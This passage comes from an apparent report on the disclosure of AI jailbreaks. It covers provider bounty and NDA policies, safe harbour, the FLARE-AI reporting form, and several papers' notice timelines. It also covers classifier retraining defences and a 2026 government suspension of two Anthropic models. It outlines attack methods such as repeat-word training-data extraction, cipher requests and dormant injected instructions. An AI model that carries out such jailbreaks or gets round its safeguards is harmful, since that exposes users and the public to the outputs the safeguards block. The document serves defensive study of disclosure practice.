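| Anthropic, email | Outside the public bounty, but welcome | Anyone | None promised | No NDA; security policy asks for silence until Anthropic agrees in writing | Finders may report similar flaws to other providers |
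| Google, in-product feedback | Outside the reward programme | Any user | None | Reward programme's terms don't apply | Reward programme's terms don't apply |
| Meta | No | No known jailbreak route | None | No jailbreak terms | No jailbreak terms |
| xAI, email | Outside the bounty, but accepted by email | Anyone | None promised | None stated with the address | None stated with the address |

Longpre and colleagues found that nine of the 12 systems they surveyed allow public disclosure. This looks more permissive than the table because they counted the companies' public security programmes, not the private bounties that pay for jailbreaks.

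### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's criticisms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their critique on 3 August 2026, drawing on their own experience in the field. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research programme. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. More outside testing would benefit organisations like his, although he also criticises companies that FAR.AI works with.

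The main complaints about reporting are that many companies have no official route for jailbreaks, that existing programmes impose NDAs that are far too broad, and that companies grade reports themselves by standards outsiders can't see.

The first point is slightly overstated. They write that someone outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to report a biology jailbreak directly to a developer, but Anthropic invites such reports by email. Their stronger point is that an email address doesn't guarantee that the right person will read the report. They say they had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention, which most finders can't do.

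The companies' own pages largely confirm the second complaint. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the article why anyone would sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, many commenters on Hacker News objected to the NDA, and one said that the work was in their area but that signing was a lot to ask. A few comments aren't enough to tell how many skilled people stay away, but a company that runs only a private bounty won't hear from those who do.

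Anthropic also confirms on its page that it grades submissions by an internal rubric. It is harder to tell whether companies grade unfairly, because the reports and grades are secret and outsiders can't compare them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a company has a reason to play down a jailbreak because it wants to boast that its safeguards held. Gleave says companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for fixes. The companies could be right in some of these disputes.

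The critique also cites the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index, which gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades are consistent with the critique, but they cover much more than how a company handles outside reports.

### Why providers limit what they accept

OpenAI's reason, given on the bounty platform Bugcrowd in 2024, was that problems with a model's behaviour aren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google made the related argument that fixes need long-term work across disciplines. Both arguments have some merit. A company that pays for a database flaw can repair it and close the case, but after paying for a jailbreak it may receive a reworded version the next week and have to decide whether to pay again.

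Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* also notes that when staff can't reproduce a bad response, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the response appears only about once in a hundred tries. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred response, they would need to send the prompt 299 times. A success rate from the finder would help them decide whether to do so.

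Companies also try to limit poor reports. Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical or false reports from automated scanners or AI, and requires a working demonstration for its public bounty. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful answers already available online. An open programme that paid for every rude or mildly forbidden answer would probably receive a huge number of mostly useless reports.

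These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but much weaker reasons not to offer a form where a finder can describe the method and get a receipt. Anthropic already accepts cyber jailbreaks without paying for them, and Anthropic and OpenAI both evidently consider some biology jailbreaks worth tens of thousands of dollars.

The best argument for confidentiality is that attackers can use a jailbreak before the provider blocks it. Even after a fix, somebody might reword the prompt and get through again, and publishing a bounty's test questions would make them useless for the next round. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that harmful answers and full prompts should stay secret. They want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected providers, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. That would keep nearly all of the protection while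 letting the public learn that a jailbreak had existed and how long the company took to fix it. This information may embarrass the company, but it doesn't help an attacker much.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

To find a jailbreak, a person usually has to ask for something the provider forbids. Longpre and Appel warn that companies' terms may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of these rules could cover ordinary safety research. A provider can reduce the risk to researchers by offering safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test its systems in good faith.

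In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against anyone it alone judges to have made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Finders must not damage systems, keep other people's data, exploit a flaw further than they need to, or threaten to publish unless the company pays. They must also obey all applicable laws, and people under US sanctions don't qualify.

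The biologist couldn't rely on this, because the policy covers technical flaws such as SQL injection and expressly excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic invites jailbreak reports in the same document, so it would look bad if it sued someone for sending one, but the promise doesn't clearly cover the testing she did beforehand. Anthropic also doesn't promise to leave her account open. The position is much clearer for people in the private bounty, because Anthropic gives them a model to attack, but they have signed the NDA.

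She would also have to wait for written confirmation before telling the public, if the policy applied to her at all. Anthropic writes that it fully supports finders' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But unlike CERT/CC and Google Project Zero, it sets no date after which finders can publish without its agreement.

X's terms have forbidden jailbreaking since January 2026, so someone who tested Grok through X might have to admit to breaking those terms to make the report that xAI asks for.

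No law plainly requires a provider to accept the biologist's report. The new laws mostly require companies to report to the authorities. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Neither law requires a company to read an outsider's email about a jailbreak that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

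Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. But the law was written for security flaws in products, and it is doubtful whether it covers a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer.

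Existing liability law might discourage companies from replying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's record of its model's risks could later help people sue it for negligence. This could explain why some companies don't reply, but there is no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence. Staying silent would also be risky, since the finder keeps a copy of the email and could produce it in court.

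### Proposals for a shared system

In March 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a more complete system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They identified three obstacles: AI researchers have no habit of reporting flaws, there are few places to report them, and outside testers have no legal protection. Their proposal has three main parts:

1. Finders would fill in a standard report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates.
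2. Providers would offer safe harbour, using legal wording supplied in the paper, and run "flaw bounties" that cover safety as well as security.
3. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, from model developers to the makers of apps that use the model. It would also set the delay before publication and deal with requests for more time.

Longpre told Andrew Myers of Stanford HAI that the framework had to become accepted practice. The team planned to build a prototype website for reports and was talking with partners about piloting the coordination centre.

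The team released the website as FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. The biologist would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes to the last, the site would not take the report and would direct her to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material can be illegal. Otherwise, she would fill in at least six fields, or up to 30 if she wanted to give more detail. The site would suggest recipients based on the models she named and produce a file that other organisations' software could read.

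She could also download the report without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI wouldn't keep a copy. Not keeping a copy is a sensible precaution because, as Longpre and colleagues recognise, a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Sending a working weapons jailbreak to a dozen inboxes at once would still be dangerous. For a report like hers, sending a short description widely and the full prompt only to providers that asked for it would be safer.

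FLARE-AI has impressive backing for a new project. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, though nobody from xAI is listed. Carnegie Mellon University, home of CERT/CC, helped develop it. The paper describes automatic delivery to dozens of possible recipients, but Zhu and colleagues say in the launch announcement that only a few organisations receive reports directly so far, so in most cases the biologist would still have to send the file herself.

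There is also little evidence that the form works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues used their comments to clarify terms and add missing options. The form can't make a company respond, and the team leaves harder questions for later research, including whether people report more flaws and whether companies respond faster.

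Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party clearinghouse with more power. It would take reports all year, have outside specialists grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company at once and set a limited embargo. Participating companies would fund rewards for finders. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. CERT/CC already does some of this for software, but it doesn't pay finders or grade biology answers. Nobody has built the full version, and it would depend on companies agreeing to pay for an organisation that might embarrass them.

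In the meantime, they ask each company to publish its grading rules, narrow its NDAs and keep its programmes open all year for a wide range of harms. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their biology programmes open all year to people they accept.

The companies can also warn one another privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In principle, a jailbreak reported to one member could reach the others without the finder contacting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share outside reports with competitors, although private sharing would be hard to see. If the biologist told only Anthropic, she couldn't assume that OpenAI or Google would hear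 about it. xAI isn't among the members that Barton-Cooper and Gleave name.

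## What researchers do before they publish

Before researchers publish an attack on a language model, they have to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to leave out. Conferences have rules on some of this, but researchers can post a preprint on arXiv without following them, as long as it passes moderation. Some researchers give the provider three months' notice, and others tell nobody beforehand.

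### Ninety days for ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely if a prompt made it repeat a word. His team didn't understand what they had found until 31 July, when they saw that long stretches of the output also appeared in a public dataset they had used in earlier research, which showed that ChatGPT was reproducing text it had memorised during training.

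Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they recovered over ten thousand training examples by spending about $200 on queries. They confirmed the examples by comparing the output with nine terabytes of text from the web. Some of the output included real contact details.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* reports that its researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company and published on 28 November. Those 90 days match the period Google Project Zero gives software makers before it discloses a flaw. The researchers also sent early drafts to the makers of the freely available models they had tested. They had understood the problem for a month and could have told OpenAI sooner, but the draft gave the company the evidence along with the claim.

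The embargo kept only part of the finding secret. In early August several other researchers found the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but none of them realised that the output was training data. For most of the embargo, then, anyone could have read how to trigger the behaviour. An attacker who saw the tweet and searched for the output online could have worked out that it was training data.

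After publication, a reporter tried the attack on ChatGPT and got a refusal, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But The Decoder's reporter could still trigger the behaviour in a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. Three months had been enough to protect ChatGPT, but not every product that used the model.

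Nasr's team had expected any quick fix to be incomplete. A provider can easily block prompts that ask for endless repetition, but the memorised training data stays in the model, and another prompt may extract it. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) describes a variation that produced the same kind of rambling in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though GPT-5-mini resisted it. The researchers didn't try to extract training data. An earlier test on another Gemini model had found that only 0.35% of the rambling was copied text, so they thought extraction would cost too much. Their result therefore shows that the behaviour can return in another company's model, but it doesn't show that private data is still leaking.

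The 2023 embargo was still worthwhile because OpenAI could block the known prompt, while the people whose details ChatGPT might reveal could do almost nothing to protect themselves.

### When providers don't reply

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how to jailbreak commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, by writing requests in cipher. After finding the attack, the researchers emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but got no meaningful feedback. They then sent a detailed report to individual Anthropic safety researchers, whose addresses they found on the company's papers. Those researchers promised to pass it on.

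They also contacted OpenAI and Google on 20 May. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and forwarded the findings to the responsible team. They reported to Google through Gemini's feedback tool, twice, with screenshots. They posted the preprint in September, over three months after their last formal report, a longer wait than Nasr's team had allowed.

This is a conscientious timeline, but it doesn't show that giving the companies time did much good. The disclosure statement mentions no fix from any of the three companies and says such findings are inherently complex to fix. OpenAI's reply does confirm that the report arrived, which many researchers can't establish. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023) describes a jailbreak that was reported to OpenAI and Google in December 2023 and to DeepSeek in June 2025, and none of them replied. Its ethics statement says the researchers left some time between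 notice and publication, but the preprint first appeared in December 2023, so OpenAI and Google had a few weeks' notice at most.

Providers respond better when they can repair the flaw. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, in which an eavesdropper infers the topic of an encrypted conversation from the pattern of its network traffic. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. Several others declined to act or never answered despite repeated reminders, so waiting for all 28 would have meant never publishing. A 45-day deadline would have made the attack public before any of the four fixes.

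The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has suggested 45 to 90 days' notice before publication, according to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024). That range comes from software security and is a sensible default, but a researcher with good reasons could give more or less notice. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes a way for customers to remove a model's safety training by retraining it on data that looks harmless. The researchers told OpenAI on 17 January 2025, received a bug bounty on 21 February and posted their preprint that month. OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that they understood the attack and had given permission to publish, so a longer delay would have achieved little.

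Coordinated disclosure does not require researchers to get the provider's permission to publish. A researcher who reports a vulnerability through CERT/CC can publish at any time, and one who treats the provider's consent as necessary lets the provider block publication. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have told some AI researchers to redact parts of their work. If researchers give a fixed publication date in their first email, the provider can ask for more time but cannot delay publication indefinitely.

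### Four disclosure statements

Preprints about attacks often end with a short ethics statement, and these statements differ widely. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) presents a new jailbreaking method. *ADVERSA* (2026) measures how well models' safeguards hold up over long conversations. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) describes a program that combines features of existing attacks. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied injected instructions that stay dormant until the user says or does something specific, and tested them on nine commercial assistants and coding agents.

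| Preprint | Providers told beforehand | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmful Prompt Laundering*, September 2025 | None mentioned | The method |
| *ADVERSA*, March 2026 | None | General description; prompts from the author on request |
| *Automated jailbreak attack*, June 2026 | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, on 21 January | A database of attack features and prompt templates |
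| Szczepaniak and colleagues, September 2026 | Notification under way but incomplete | Overall success rates; generator for vetted researchers on request |

*ADVERSA* states that it did not report its jailbreaks to anyone because they relied on well-known ways of framing a request, such as presenting it as academic work, and that it withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. These reasons are compatible, since a technique can be common knowledge while a particular wording is new. But if the exact prompts could help attackers, they were probably also worth sending to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models they had worked on.

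The June preprint is nearly the opposite case. Its authors gave four companies technical reports at least four months before posting it. They then released their templates so that other people could audit and reproduce the work, although their statement describes the disclosure process as still open "at the time of this submission". That may mean submission to a conference well before June, so the companies may have finished by then. A line added on the day of posting would have made this clear.

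Szczepaniak and colleagues say they follow coordinated disclosure, but they posted the preprint before they had finished notifying the affected companies. They are withholding the dataset, the program that generates the attacks and product-specific details until every company has been notified and had a standard period to respond. This protects the companies' customers reasonably well, but the preprint names the nine products and reports that the attacks succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials on them. A company could therefore have learned from the preprint that its product was vulnerable before it was notified.

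*Harmful Prompt Laundering* mentions no notice to providers, though its authors may have sent one. They say they released the method to help others build better defences, and that they would delete the harmful answers after the research. *Moral Combat* (2026), an October preprint, likewise argues that openness raises awareness and motivates developers to build better safeguards, but does not mention notifying any developer. If the aim is better safeguards, emailing developers is an obvious first step and takes very little effort.

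Some researchers notify makers too late for the notice to be useful. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) describes an attack on five safety classifiers. The researchers reported it to the makers in October 2026 and released the paper the same month, noting that none had responded, so the makers had at most a few weeks' notice. The paper includes a defence that the makers could adopt, which may help them more than an extra month with only a description of the problem.

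### How common is prior notice?

Four preprints, or even a dozen, are too few to show what most jailbreak researchers do. Nobody appears to have counted disclosure practices in jailbreak papers alone, but two studies have counted them in neighbouring fields.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024. None declared any coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics at all. Many of the papers attacked older, freely available models such as BERT, or small models the researchers had trained themselves. Researchers who attacked their own models had no outside company to tell. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention disclosure either.

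Happe and Cito reviewed 54 papers and preprints about AI agents that break into computers in *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026). In nine, the researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none of the nine reported telling the model's provider. In three other papers, the researchers said they had contacted a provider about dangerous abilities they had observed. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers in this field have come to see a bypass as a by-product of their work that isn't worth reporting.

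Neither result applies directly to jailbreak preprints. The researchers in Happe and Cito's study wanted to test hacking agents and only needed the model to cooperate, whereas the bypass is the main finding of a jailbreak paper. Nine papers is also a small sample. Even if it were random, finding no reports in it would be consistent with a true reporting rate as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence. Lent and colleagues found their papers with search terms such as "backdoor" and "inversion", and they left out preprints, including the one by Zou and colleagues, who did warn providers. The two studies are good evidence that researchers who attack language models don't yet routinely give prior notice, but they don't provide a reporting rate for jailbreak papers.

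Both studies also count only what researchers wrote down. Someone who quietly emailed OpenAI and didn't mention it would count as having told nobody.

### Does publishing help defenders?

Researchers who publish an attack usually argue that defenders need to know about it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when this is true. They were writing about the debate over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages because it feared misuse. Critics of the delay had borrowed arguments from software security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this was right for software because a patch is usually quick to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users easily. They give a counterexample from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key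 from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems with other locks, so locksmiths called him irresponsible.

They suggest asking whether attackers would have found the technique anyway and whether they could use it, then whether defenders have a good solution and can spread it cheaply. Their answers for software, and the likely answers for jailbreaks, look like this:

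| Question | Flaw in ordinary software | Jailbreak of a chatbot on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Often, because many people try similar wording |
| Can they use what is published? | Very easily if it includes working code | Often by copying a prompt |
| Is there an effective fix? | Usually a complete one | Usually a partial one |
| How hard is it to spread the fix? | Easy with automatic updates | Easy, because the provider controls the servers |

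The last answer is quite different for a model that people have downloaded, since nobody can force them to install a safer version.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They were mainly thinking of harms such as faked voices and mass-produced false news, where defenders would have to change how people trust one another. Blocking a jailbreak is easier than changing that, so publishing jailbreaks may be less harmful than their conclusion suggests, depending largely on how well providers can block them.

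### Blocking a jailbreak from one example

The best evidence that a provider can act on a report comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, which tested how quickly a defence could adapt to six known types of jailbreak. Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Take one successful example of each type.
2. Have a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each type, aimed at different harmful requests.
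3. Retrain a safety classifier on these imitations together with ordinary, harmless requests.

On average over three models, including GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%. The researchers had also prepared a variant of each type, for example by switching to a different code or adding misspellings. The retrained classifier cut the variants' success rate by 93.6%, with only a minimal increase in refusals of harmless requests. (One of the six types already hid requests in a cipher, and it had some success on GPT-4o. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* to be the first cipher jailbreak of commercial models, unless its authors mean only arbitrary ciphers.)

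These are large improvements and support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But the variants did noticeably better than the originals. Suppose an attack and its variant each worked half the time before the retraining. Afterwards, the original would work about 0.2% of the time and the variant about 3.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need nearly 350 tries for an even chance of success with the original and only about 22 with the variant.

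A real attacker might do even better, because Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance instead of studying the new classifier and designing an attack to beat it. They also assumed that the provider could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is easier when someone reports them.

Other tests measure how well a variant of an attack works against a defence trained on something else. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested a model trained to resist prompt injection, which ignored every ordinary injected command but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones. OpenAI's November 2023 update reduced the success rate of the prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected, but rewording the prompts partly restored it.

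One example of an attack can lead to a fix that blocks most related attacks. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, this is a strong argument for telling the provider but a much weaker one for publishing the example. The provider can train its classifier on a prompt sent by private email, while publishing the prompt lets attackers start looking for variants.

Publication helps more when there are many defenders. The makers of separate safety classifiers and smaller chatbots need to know what to look for, but they may never receive a private report because researchers wouldn't think to email many of them. These companies could use a result from Szczepaniak and colleagues, who retrained existing detectors on examples of delayed injections, which no earlier dataset had included. Attacks on a live system then succeeded in about 8% of cases, down from 34%. Their own detector lowered the rate to 3%,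 though they hadn't tested it against someone trying to evade it.

Several preprints justify publication by pointing out that similar attacks are already public. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (2024) gives this as a reason for releasing everything, though its authors told OpenAI and Anthropic first. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of reasoning because if every researcher decides that one more attack makes no difference, the field publishes a great many of them. They recommend that researchers ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. This standard seems too strict for a technique that thousands of people on Reddit already use. It works better against the assumption that researchers don't need to notify providers, since a provider may know about a general technique and still lack a working example of it.

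### Withholding the prompts

Many researchers publish a description of their method but keep the prompts private. How much this helps depends on how much of the attack is in the description. If the attack is to present a request as academic work, for example, anyone can write such a prompt after reading one sentence. Szczepaniak and colleagues withhold their generator, but the preprint explains the general form of the attack, lists the kinds of parts it needs and prints two short illustrations. A capable reader could write new attack prompts from this. The details about the nine products are harder to reconstruct, and keeping those private probably protects people.

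Fang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of withholding prompts. Their system turns published jailbreak papers into working code, so a written description can be enough for someone with similar tools to rebuild an attack. The test is imperfect because some papers print sample prompts even when they come without code. The researchers acknowledge that their system could aid misuse by making known attacks easier to run at scale.

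Withholding a working prompt mostly stops people who would copy it but wouldn't bother to reconstruct it. There are many such people, so it is worth withholding the prompt for a few months while a provider trains its classifier. This does little to stop someone with technical skill and a strong motive.

The harm to other researchers from withholding code or prompts is easier to see. Lent and colleagues found that 36% of the papers they studied had no usable public code, either because the researchers hadn't released any or the link didn't work. They argue that this can favour attackers, who have a strong reason to spend time rebuilding a technique, while defenders are busy with other work. Withholding material also makes results harder to check. *ADVERSA* partly concerns how reliably language models judge whether an attack has succeeded, and outsiders who want to examine those judgments must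 ask the author for the prompts.

Researchers have tried several ways to share an attack with only some people. *RL-JACK* (2024) offered its prompts only to people with a verified educational email address. This is easy to administer, but it would admit any curious student and exclude independent researchers such as Johann Rehberger. Szczepaniak and colleagues plan to vet each applicant, which is safer but takes time and relies on them to choose fairly.

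*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) publishes its test procedure, scoring rules and versions of the prompts with the dangerous parts removed. Affected providers and conference reviewers can get the full transcripts in confidence. The authors can also supply a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of the complete archive, which lets an auditor confirm that everyone received the same unaltered files. This prevents anyone from replacing a transcript later without detection, but it doesn't show that the experiments were done well.

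Among these examples, Szczepaniak and colleagues are unusual in tying public release to the end of the providers' repair period. *ADVERSA* and *RL-JACK* set no such condition, so other researchers may still have to ask for the prompts long after the affected models have been retired.

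## The Fable 5 report of June 2026 and the scoring of severity

Most jailbreak reports have little visible effect, but in June 2026 the US government responded to one by barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, three days after their launch. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. The industry had no agreed way to judge how serious it was, so the company proposed one.

### From launch to suspension and back

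Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to the public, with classifiers meant to block the most dangerous abilities. A good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore give the user something close to Mythos 5.

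Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Its legal basis was export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic, officials didn't explain the national security concern in the letter and had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

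It is unclear who told the government. Anthropic's statement of 12 June doesn't mention Amazon. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that the order came after the government "became aware of" a report by Amazon researchers. Tom's Hardware also credits Amazon researchers with flagging the technique, but that doesn't show whether they told Anthropic or the government first. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so officials apparently hadn't confirmed which report they were relying on.

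Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and takes part in Project Glasswing, so its researchers were much better connected than most people who find jailbreaks. Pliny announced a separate jailbreak of Fable 5 the same week, but Anthropic did not link that jailbreak to the order in either of its statements.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. CyberScoop reports that, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached an agreement that included new safeguards against jailbreaks. The headline of *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

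### What the technique produced

On 12 June, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* gives the prompt as "fix this code", without naming a source. In its later account, Anthropic said Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, something its first statement had left out.

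The exploit code is awkward for Anthropic because of how the company classifies requests. Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which Fable 5 should always refuse.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it can better identify legitimate users.
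- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as a "safety margin".
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, which Fable 5 should allow.

Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached only into the safety margin and involved routine defensive work. This is a fair description of finding known, minor flaws, but it fits the exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. However, defenders often write a short demonstration to confirm that a flaw is real, and a demonstration of a minor flaw may not help an attacker much.

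Anthropic's main defence is that weaker models could do the same things. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that's right, an attacker gained nothing from jailbreaking Fable 5 that wasn't already available elsewhere.

But the comparison covers only the flaws that Fable 5 was reported to find, and what the technique could have found in other software matters more. Someone might have used the same request on a codebase with flaws that weaker models can't find. The classifiers might have blocked that attempt, or it might have worked just as well. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but it describes no test on harder code in either of its statements. It also doesn't give the prompts or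 the number of attempts, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker models succeeded as reliably as Fable 5 or only once each.

Anthropic was also well placed to check whether anyone else had used the technique, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days and the model had been public for only three days. Neither statement reports the results of such a check.

### Was the order justified?

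The government treated the bypass as a national security matter but gave Anthropic no detailed reasons. The best argument for acting quickly is probably that officials couldn't yet know how much the technique could bypass. Fable 5 was built on the same model as Mythos 5, and Techzine mentions a claim that the NSA, a US intelligence agency, had seen Mythos break into classified systems within hours. An official who believed this might reasonably have wanted to suspend access before investigating.

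An export control was a strange way to do it, though. On its face, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a foreign engineer at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the problem. It protected against American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

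Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases by the leading ones, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Before launch, the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. They found no universal jailbreak, though testers looking for one can easily miss a narrow bypass.

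The suspension looks excessive on the evidence Anthropic has published, but Anthropic selected that evidence, and the government may have had other information. Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admits it knows very little about the specifics. Other companies still took the order seriously. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models for a staggered release, and Techzine thinks this was probably because of what had happened to Fable 5.

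### What CAISI and others confirmed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agree they are "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which negotiated the agreement.

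If CAISI did consider the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, that supports Anthropic's view that Fable 5 wasn't generally unsafe. But it doesn't show that the Amazon technique was harmless, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

Anthropic claims that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't say how many attempts it tested or whether they included reworded versions. Rewording could matter a great deal, as it did in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic also doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier now flags. No independent party has publicly checked the block rate or the increase in flagged harmless requests, or repeated the comparison with weaker models.

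The outside evidence on universal jailbreaks is better. According to the press release for the leaderboard described earlier, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the team combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. The team counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and none met that standard on Fable 5. But a technique that only finds flaws in code would fail this test however useful it was to an attacker, so the result is little help in judging Amazon's discovery.

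### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get its level.

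The last column of this table estimates how the Amazon technique would do, going by Anthropic's description of it.

| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences if misused | Zero, if weaker models really matched it |
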